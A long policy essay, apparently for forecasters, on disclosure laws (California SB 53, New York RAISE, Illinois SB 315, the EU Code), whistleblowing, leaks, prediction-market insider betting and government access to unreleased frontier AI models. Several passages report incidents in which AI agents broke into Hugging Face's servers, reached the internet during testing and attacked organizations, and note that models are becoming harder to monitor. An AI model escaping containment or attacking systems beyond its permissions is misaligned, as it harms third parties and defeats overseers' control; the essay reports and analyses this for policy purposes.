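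Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These reports are confidential too. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, without naming the companies.

SB 53 was in force when Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. Even if the model was above the compute threshold, Anthropic didn't have to publish anything about it until selected partners got access six weeks later. The state may have received a confidential summary in the meantime, but forecasters would not have known.

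### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the amendment adopted the same revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

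New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California does. Large developers must also register with an office in the Department of Financial Services. They have to give their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but the act doesn't require them to list any models. The office can add reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency.

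Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It uses the same thresholds, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and requires similar confidential summaries about internal use. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, though large developers have until 2028 to publish a framework.

From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a first in the United States. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. But the audit covers the company's compliance and internal controls, so a developer could pass without revealing anything about how good its internal models are.

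The penalties are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $1 million on compute about every 13 minutes. Damage to a company's reputation is probably a stronger deterrent.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its main provisions for frontier developers are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk, so the EU's threshold is a tenth of the American ones. A company that doesn't sign has to show its compliance with the act another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

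Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also submit a Model Report before placing a model on the market. This report contains much more than the American laws require, including the model's architecture and capabilities, and how the company trained it and has used it to develop other models. The public sees less, because signatories have to publish summaries of these documents only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

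Another chapter of the Code requires companies to document how much compute and energy they used and to give the AI Office this information on request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Code encourages but does not require them to publish it. Companies must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

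Signatories must make forecasts themselves, which is the most interesting requirement for a forecaster. They divide each risk into tiers based on what models can do, and must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. If a company defined a tier for models that can automate AI research, the AI Office would receive an insider forecast of the event outsiders most want to predict.

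### What a forecaster would learn

A forecaster would most like to know how capable the best internal model is, when staff first used it, how much faster research has become, and how much compute the company plans to use. None of the four regimes requires a company to publish any of this before it releases a model.

| Regime | Capability of the best internal model | Date of first internal use | Research speed-up | Compute plans |
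|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not public; the state learns only what a risk summary includes | Not required | Only if a risk summary includes it | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Not required | As in California | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California; auditors may see more from 2028 | Not required | As in California | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office gets a description before market placement; coverage of purely internal models is unclear | Not specifically required, though the Model Report describes past use | No figure required, but the Model Report covers use in developing models | No plans required; past compute on request |

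### Models below the threshold

The three American state laws define frontier models by the number of operations used to train them, which companies rarely publish. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its Claude models that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The laws do not treat such models as frontier models, even those among the best in the world.

For a model below the state threshold, the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report, summarize risks from internal use or report incidents. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't cover the model either. If the company has trained at least one larger model, it must still publish a framework and meet the other duties for that model. California's whistleblower protections would also cover its employees, including when they report dangers from its smaller models. If the company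 has never trained or started to train a larger model, the state laws don't apply to it. The EU's threshold would still include models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

Anthropic probably remains covered, because its Mythos and Fable models may be above the threshold. But outsiders can't easily tell which of its other models are above it. Vladimir Nesov's original and revised estimates for the Claude Opus 4 series, for example, are on opposite sides of the threshold.

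The operations counted toward the threshold include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that used 6 × 10²⁵ operations in pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning is above it. The laws do not mention compute that a company uses to generate training data with another model, so a company might train a small model on a large one's answers and count only the small model's own training.

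Algorithmic progress makes any fixed compute threshold less useful over time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. The last figure is below the EU's threshold.

Lowering the threshold could extend the rules to more companies than they were written for. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that it would apply to only five to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and suggested that the Commission consider thresholds based on capabilities. Such thresholds would follow the frontier better, but someone would have to test a model to know whether the law covers it, and for an internal model that would usually be the developer. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes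 to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies and models the law covers.

### Gaps in the rules on internal models

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the European rules and the laws of California and New York treat models that never leave the company. Kwon and Casper completed the analysis before Illinois passed its law.

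California and New York require a company's framework to describe how it reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word, so it is unclear which internal uses count. This matters less for the confidential summaries, which must cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, extensive or not.

It is less clear whether Europe's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act applies to general-purpose models placed on the market, which seems to exclude internal ones. But it also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and under one of its recitals, a model built into such a system counts as being on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internally deployed models would be covered this way, because companies connect them to tools and other software. They also think the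 exemption for scientific research is too narrow to cover commercial AI development. No court has tested this reading. Even if it is right, they expect regulators to learn about purely internal models mainly from the general safety framework, not from detailed Model Reports.

Disclosures can also go out of date. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further on the company's own code and connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company decides which changes are big enough to require a new disclosure, and it may judge each one too small. It might also have adapted the original model into several versions for different jobs. Regulators would get a summary at the end of the quarter, but that could already be out of date too.

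For forecasters, the most important gap is that regulators can't check what companies tell them. The state laws require summaries but not the test results behind them. Regulators also can't ask useful questions about a model they don't know exists. New York's register will help the state identify companies, but not their internal models. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins.

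Illinois's audits should narrow this gap, because an outsider will be able to compare a company's published documents with the unredacted originals. Forecasters would still not see the better information regulators get unless someone published it.

### What companies could disclose

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list of disclosures about the models that developers use internally. The list covers publicly available models too, if the company relies on them for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data.

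Several of their proposals would help forecasters directly. Companies would report how their internal models score on a few public benchmarks relevant to AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, and in which areas those models are well ahead of public ones. They would state what share of their internal inference compute goes to these models, averaged over the previous month. They would also describe which tasks the models do, how long the models usually work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The other proposals cover safeguards, prohibited uses and who has access to the models.

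Under the proposal, companies would update the benchmark scores after every major change to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. On this schedule, Mythos Preview's first scores should have been available soon after staff began using it, though companies could restrict sensitive information to regulators or other trusted parties.

The list would still leave out much of what forecasters need, including when staff first used a model, how much faster research has become and how much compute the company plans to use. Charnock and colleagues also note that the best models may be approaching the maximum scores on the benchmarks they suggest, in which case a big improvement might barely raise the scores.

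### What companies disclose voluntarily

Some companies publish more than any of these laws require. Anthropic has given the date when staff first used Mythos Preview, scores for several unreleased models and an estimate of its research speed-up. It also reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. OpenAI has published its pretraining losses and disclosed that researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of later versions of Codex. The main information missing from these disclosures is the companies' compute plans.

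But companies decide when to publish. Anthropic gave the date of first use only after the model had been in use for six weeks. Its August risk report was somewhat out of date when it appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI also don't have to keep updating the figures they published in late 2026.

Developers have sometimes published system cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. Under SB 53, a large developer could no longer delay the report by calling a release experimental, because the report is due as soon as outsiders can use the model. It could still omit the report for a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

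The laws may also do little to stop companies from being vague about their progress. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put its research speed-up below a factor of two, while the private version described a factor of two as plausible. The state laws prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate, so it would probably have been lawful.

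### What listed companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the material risks to its business, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. This gives companies a strong reason to mention developments they might otherwise keep quiet. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for faster research, which was a clearer warning than the one in its August risk report.

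Forecasters shouldn't take every such warning as a prediction, though. A company is much more likely to get into trouble for omitting a risk than for mentioning one that never happens, so its lawyers have reason to include even unlikely events. A warning that something "may" happen could therefore mean a probability of 10% or 80%.

Securities filings are more useful for estimating compute. Listed companies report their research spending and must describe major future commitments, which can include contracts for cloud computing. Suppose a developer reports that it will spend $90 billion on compute over three years. A forecaster can estimate $30 billion a year, but she doesn't know how much of it will go to research and training. That amount would be $12 billion a year at a 40% share and $21 billion at 70%.

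Listed companies have no general duty to reveal every important fact, including a new capability, as soon as they learn it. They can usually stay silent as long as this doesn't make their other statements misleading. How important a fact is to investors also depends on the size of the company. One unreleased model could be material to Anthropic's investors but much less important to those of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has many other businesses. Both companies could therefore follow the rules and give forecasters very different amounts of information.

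### The case for keeping more secret

Developers' main objection to disclosure is that it would help their rivals. A company could use a competitor's compute figures to infer the competitor's priorities, or to learn of a new training run long before the resulting model is released. Even a test score can help rivals by showing that something is possible and worth trying. OpenAI's rivals would have benefited from knowing early that its reasoning models worked, even without knowing how.

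This objection is stronger for details of training methods, which can teach a rival a lot, than for scores and dates, which reveal less about how to build the model. Forecasters don't need the training details. They mostly need to know what the models can do and how fast they are improving. The strength of the objection also depends on what rivals already know. If information flows fairly freely between the leading companies, as one of Buck's readers thought, secrecy does more to keep the public uninformed than to protect a lead over other frontier developers.

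Security is a better reason for withholding details of safeguards, because attackers could use those details to get around them. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could exploit the same information. The California Legislature gave a similar reason for keeping its reports confidential, saying that they might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That makes sense for a report on a security breach, but disclosing the date when employees first used a model seems less likely to endanger anyone.

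More disclosure could also intensify the race between developers. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its compute to automated AI research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same. Secrecy might slow them down for a while, but it would also prevent governments from responding. Both effects are hard to measure, and the balance probably depends on how close the competitors are. If one company is far ahead, revealing its lead could prompt its rivals to speed up, while companies that already assume they are level would learn less from each other's figures.

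Companies may also worry that disclosure will attract criticism or regulation. Charnock and colleagues accept that this is a real drawback, but argue that companies still benefit if outsiders find a problem before it causes an accident. Companies may disagree, and a duty to report whatever they measure could give them a reason to measure less. Requiring specific tests would reduce this incentive.

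### Kokotajlo's case for transparency

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would be much more dangerous than disclosure as companies approach human-level AI. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argues that secrecy would leave a few people to decide whether a powerful model was safe, because most AI safety experts would be outside the company and unable to find its mistakes. Secrecy would also concentrate power, because the few people who knew about the model could decide how to use it before anyone else could object.

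In 2024 he wrote an essay for *Time* with Dean Ball, a policy writer who was more skeptical of AI regulation. They proposed that developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, rather than waiting until they release the model. This would directly address the release lag. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to announce Mythos Preview's hacking ability when its staff discovered it, though it might have had to withhold the details until software makers had fixed the flaws.

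Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for information about what a model can do. It's weaker for information about how the model was built, which could help a less careful developer catch up. His argument about outside experts also assumes they could do something useful with the information. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives that assumption some support, since many forecasters changed their minds because of a few published figures.

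### Delayed, rescaled and combined figures

Companies could reduce the risks by publishing figures after a delay. If they published test scores every three months, and each set was two months old when it came out, forecasters' latest figures would always be between two and five months old. If capability doubled every four months, those figures would show between 42% and 71% of the current level. Forecasters could correct for most of this gap because they would know how old the figures were. A regular series would also show changes in the pace of progress, which cause much larger forecasting errors than a known delay.

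Developers could also publish changes instead of absolute amounts. For example, a developer could report that its next model will use three times as much training compute as its last one, without revealing either total. Charnock and colleagues think this is feasible because Anthropic already tracks the growth of its compute in a similar way. Forecasters would learn less about how much compute the company currently uses, but they would get a good measure of how quickly that amount was growing.

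Combining figures from several companies gives them limited protection because there are so few companies. If two companies score 180 and 186 on an index and the published average is 183, each can work out the other's score. With four companies, each can calculate the average of the other three. If only the highest score were published, the leader would learn that it was ahead, and every other company would learn how far behind it was.

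Forecasts may be easier to combine than test scores, since they reveal less about any one model. The European Commission's chapter already allows companies to base their timeline estimates on surveys and joint estimates. If the AI Office published the median date and the range of answers, outsiders could compare their own forecasts with those of people who have seen the internal models. In New York, the office that will enforce the RAISE Act has the power to add publication requirements, and it could use that power to ask for capability scores after a delay, at least for models above 10²⁶ operations.

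## What whistleblowers, the press and prediction markets reveal

Under the disclosure laws, developers still decide most of what the public learns about their unreleased models. But employees who speak out, reporters with inside sources and people who bet on the next release can reveal information without the developer's consent.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage it. He refused, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law offered him little protection.

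That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared were legal. The letter asked companies to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after those channels failed.

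Former employees of AI companies now often criticize them openly. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. A month earlier, a researcher who had just left Anthropic said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed. These warnings are good evidence of how worried some insiders are, but that worry is only loosely related to how fast the models are improving.

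### Whom the law protects

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protected whistleblowers in every industry, and SB 53 added protections for AI whistleblowers. The European Union relies on its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| Law | Who may report | To whom | About what | Remedy for retaliation |
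|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Lawsuit, court orders, attorney's fees |
| Section 1102.5 | Any employee | A government agency or a manager | A suspected breach of law | Lawsuit |
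| EU directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | The employer or the authorities; the public in limited cases | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws | Compensation; the employer must justify its action |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees | The federal government, including Congress, or the employer | A substantial and specific danger, a breach of law, or a security lapse | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |

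SB 53's whistleblower protections cover fewer people than the bill's early supporters wanted. According to the California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from the provisions. One critic told the San Francisco Public Press that lawmakers had "winnowed" the protections down to certain staff and certain kinds of threat. The reported danger must also be great enough to meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

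Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and send summaries to its officers and directors quarterly. A researcher's concerns can therefore reach the board, but the public doesn't see them.

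In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened a channel where people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The EU's whistleblower directive goes further than Californian law by sometimes protecting people who speak to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. A researcher in San Francisco could use the channel but would probably struggle to enforce the directive against an American employer.

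Grassley's bill would protect people who report dangers that break no law and fall short of a catastrophe. He introduced it on May 15, 2025, and it went to the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, and in August they were still urging Congress to pass it.

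### An employee who knows only that a model is very good

Suppose an engineer at a Californian developer learns that an unreleased model is a year ahead of what outside forecasters expect. She thinks the model is safe, and as far as she knows the company has obeyed the law. A forecaster would want to know what she has learned.

None of these laws would protect her if she spoke to a forecaster. SB 53 probably doesn't cover her job, and she has no catastrophic risk or violation to report. Section 1102.5 and the EU directive both require a suspected breach of law. Grassley's bill wouldn't help even if Congress passed it, because she sees no danger. The company could fire her and might sue her for breach of confidentiality.

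Her position would change if the company had published a risk report denying that it had such a model. If the model was above SB 53's compute threshold and she reasonably believed the denial was a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, she could report it to the attorney general. If the company had also sold shares to the public, she could tell the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had misled investors. Either agency would then know about the model, but forecasters would learn of it only if the agency acted publicly.

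Whistleblower laws do little to narrow the information gap directly. They protect people who report danger or lawbreaking to someone who can act on it, while forecasters mostly want ordinary facts about capabilities and dates.

### OpenAI's dismissals in the fall of 2026

An employee can also lose her job for talking to an independent safety organization. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, though he said that talking to METR was his job.

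OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, but they dispute this. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still access because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared.

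The law probably would not have protected them anyway. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI as saying that Californian law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He added that it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. A company needs some control over its secrets, but an employee who works with evaluators now has reason to say as little as possible, even when the company invited the evaluators in.

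Even employees who use the right channel can find retaliation hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

### What anonymous sources can establish

An employee with no legal protection can still talk to a reporter who promises not to name her. Anonymous sources are most useful for simple facts, such as a model's existence, code name or planned release date. A reporter can check these with other people, and later events will usually confirm or refute them. Sources are much less reliable about how good a model is, because "a huge leap" means different things to different people.

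The people who talk are also unrepresentative, because those with strong opinions are more likely to talk. Suppose 100 employees have tried a new model. Twenty think it is a breakthrough, 60 think it is about as good as they expected, and 20 are disappointed. A reporter might hear from ten of the first group, three of the second and five of the third. More than half of her 18 sources would then call the model a breakthrough, although only a fifth of the employees who tried it think so, and her story could mislead readers even if she quoted every source accurately.

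Editors add to this effect because surprising claims make better stories. Companies also sometimes leak flattering claims on purpose, especially when they are raising money. Both are further reasons for caution about the Axios report of November 2026.

Leaked documents avoid some of these problems. A table of test scores doesn't depend on a source's memory or mood, though someone still chose which table to leak. In accidental leaks, like the documents that Anthropic's website exposed before the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, no source chose what to reveal.

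### A leak that proved right and one that misled

In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which some staff thought could be a breakthrough. Its sources said the system could solve grade-school math problems, and that this had made researchers very optimistic about its future. Reuters could not verify the claims. Math at that level was not impressive in itself, so a skeptic could reasonably have ignored the story.

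Ten months later OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models that grew out of this work. Forecasters who had taken the leak seriously had an early warning of the most important change in AI training for years. The researchers' excitement about the method was the useful part of the leak, since the test result revealed little. But the story gave no details of how the method worked or how much it would improve models, so even a forecaster who believed it could not have used it to predict a score.

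A leak about Orion, OpenAI's next large model, was less helpful. The Verge reported in October 2024 that OpenAI planned to launch it by December, and that an executive had described it as potentially up to 100 times as powerful as GPT-4. Sam Altman dismissed the report as fake news. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it scored above GPT-4o but below o1, which was already available. The executive may have meant computing power, but most readers would have expected a much larger improvement.

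Other reporting corrected this impression before the release. In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion was a much smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. The report described the model fairly, but some readers mistook it for evidence that AI progress as a whole was slowing, just as reasoning models were starting to speed it up.

### Bets on OpenAI's releases

Insiders can also reveal what they know by betting on it. In February 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which summarizes a Wired report, quotes a spokesperson saying that company policy prohibits this. OpenAI did not name the employee or identify the bets.

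Other employees may have done the same. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can see what each account, or wallet, has bought but not who owns it. The financial data company Unusual Whales searched these records for bets on OpenAI going back to March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades. It considered each wallet's age and trading history and the size of the bet. Many of the flagged trades concerned release dates, including those of GPT-5 and the video model Sora.

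The clearest case came before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, 13 wallets with no previous activity, all opened within 40 hours of the announcement, bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes a new wallet that made more than $16,000 in November 2023 by betting that Altman would return as chief executive, then became inactive.

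These patterns are suspicious, but they don't prove that the owners worked at OpenAI. Some may have heard a rumor, noticed a change on OpenAI's website or been lucky. Analysts can also overstate their case by looking mainly at winners. In a study of Polymarket by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, 152 wallets that bet on military events won 97.2% of the time and made $8 million, according to inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026). But the study selected wallets that had made a successful long-shot bet, so their win rate was bound to look high.

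### How an informed trade moves a price

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company releases a model this week, and its price is 20 cents. Other traders are offering to sell 1,000 contracts at each whole-cent price from 21 to 60 cents. An employee who knows that the launch is on Thursday buys all 40,000 for $16,200. The last trade is at 60 cents, so the implied chance of a launch rises from 20% to 60%. On Thursday she collects $40,000, a profit of $23,800.

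Other traders must judge whether the buyer knew something. A trader might put the chance of a launch at 95% if the buyer is an insider and 20% if the buyer is a gambler with no information. If the trader thinks the two are equally likely, the right price is the average, 57.5 cents. The buyer is more likely to be an insider if a new wallet makes one large bet just before a launch. David Szakonyi, a cofounder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, says that big traders and bots often copy unusual bets. The price can therefore keep rising after the insider has stopped buying.

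### Why markets reveal dates better than capabilities

A release date is nearly ideal for an insider who wants to bet, because many employees know it a few days ahead, the event is public, and the contract pays out soon afterwards. An engineer who knows that an unreleased model is remarkable has a harder time finding a suitable bet. Contracts usually cover public events, since a contract on a model's internal score could not be settled unless the company published the score.

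Some contracts come closer to measuring capability. Polymarket has run markets on which company's model will lead a public ranking at the end of a month, and an employee who expected her company's next model to take first place could bet on it. But she would also need to know that the model would be released before the deadline. If the price rose, an outsider couldn't tell whether the buyer knew about a better model or an earlier launch. The outsider also couldn't tell how large the model's lead would be, because the bet is only on which company takes first place.

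The warning also comes very late. The bets placed from the wallets gave observers less than two days' notice of the launch of OpenAI's browser, which is little help in predicting when AI will automate AI research. Such bets also don't show when staff first used a model.

### Whether insiders should be allowed to bet

Supporters of insider trading on prediction markets argue that it makes prices more accurate. An employee who can profit from her knowledge has a reason to reveal it, and the public can see the price for free. Gizmodo reports that prediction markets at first indicated they would welcome such bets. Tarek Mansour, the chief executive of the exchange Kalshi, says that public trading records also make insiders easier to catch (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). But that supports enforcing a ban, and the more effectively platforms enforce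 it, the less inside information their prices will contain.

Traders on the other side pay for that accuracy. In the example above, they lost the $23,800 that the employee gained. If they expect to meet insiders often, they will offer fewer contracts or demand better prices, and the market will become less useful on questions where no insider has an advantage. Platforms have a commercial reason to prevent this, and *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026) describes Kalshi's attempt to show that it polices insider trades.

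Betting could also affect decisions inside the company. An engineer who has bet $20,000 on a Thursday launch has a reason to keep quiet if she finds a safety problem on Wednesday. She might instead bet on a delay and then help cause one. Rivals can see the trades as easily as forecasters can. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) makes a similar point about military markets, where foreign intelligence agencies could watch for insiders' bets.

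For forecasters of AI progress, the benefits of insider betting seem too small to justify its drawbacks. Insiders' bets mostly reveal launch dates a few days early, while the information that would change a long-range forecast is hard to bet on. A developer could learn more from its employees by running an internal market with small prizes and questions about unreleased models. If it agreed to publish the prices a few months later, outsiders would also see what staff had expected of those models.

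## What governments can demand to see

Leaks and bets reveal only part of what insiders know. A government with the right legal powers can ask a developer for the rest, and punish it for refusing or for giving a false answer. State laws and the EU's Code of Practice require routine filings, but these powers produce nothing until an official decides to use them. The European Union has the strongest of these powers on paper. The United States and Britain rely mostly on access that companies have agreed to give.

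### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office can start by requesting documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can include the source code. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe.

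A company that gives misleading answers, refuses access or breaks the main rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's September 2026 revenue of around $65 billion a year, 3% would be nearly $2 billion, or about 18 days of its compute spending. The actual maximum is lower for now because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year.

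The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, had found the office very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

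That summer OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked for more detail about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

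On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

An investigation that opened in December would start five months after OpenAI's disclosure. If capability doubles every four months, the companies' best models would be about 2.4 times as capable by then as those involved in the incidents. The reported questions also concern safety more than the pace of progress, so officials might not learn how good the best internal models are, even from full answers.

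### Whether the research exemption covers unreleased models

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that both incidents therefore fall outside the Commission's authority, because they happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the incidents as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

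People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real servers. But the companies had meant the tests to stay in a closed environment, so it isn't clear that this exclusion applies.

The Commission's powers when nothing has gone wrong matter more to forecasters. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for six weeks before the company announced it. The Commission probably had no power to ask about that use if it still counted as research or testing. Kwon and Casper favor the reading that everyday use by staff put the model into service, in which case the Act applied.

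### What the United States required until 2025

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. The order required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about the training, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), how the company protected them, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100 chips, had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

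In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly and extending them to activities planned for the next six months. The change would have given officials regular information about compute plans, which developers seldom disclose voluntarily. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department finalized its rule.

In 2026, the rule would not have required Anthropic to report test results for most of that year's Claude models, because it trained them with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The duty to report clusters would have remained more useful, since it didn't depend on how much compute went into any one model. Forecasters would not have seen either kind of report. A president could bring back a similar rule without a new law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act.

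### What American officials see now

The federal government now gets most of its access by agreement. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to reviews before release. These agreements center on models that a company plans to release, so the testers may never see a model that the company keeps for its own research.

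In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The request was not a legal order, but earlier in the year the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A developer that refuses a voluntary review has to consider whether the government might impose a similar block.

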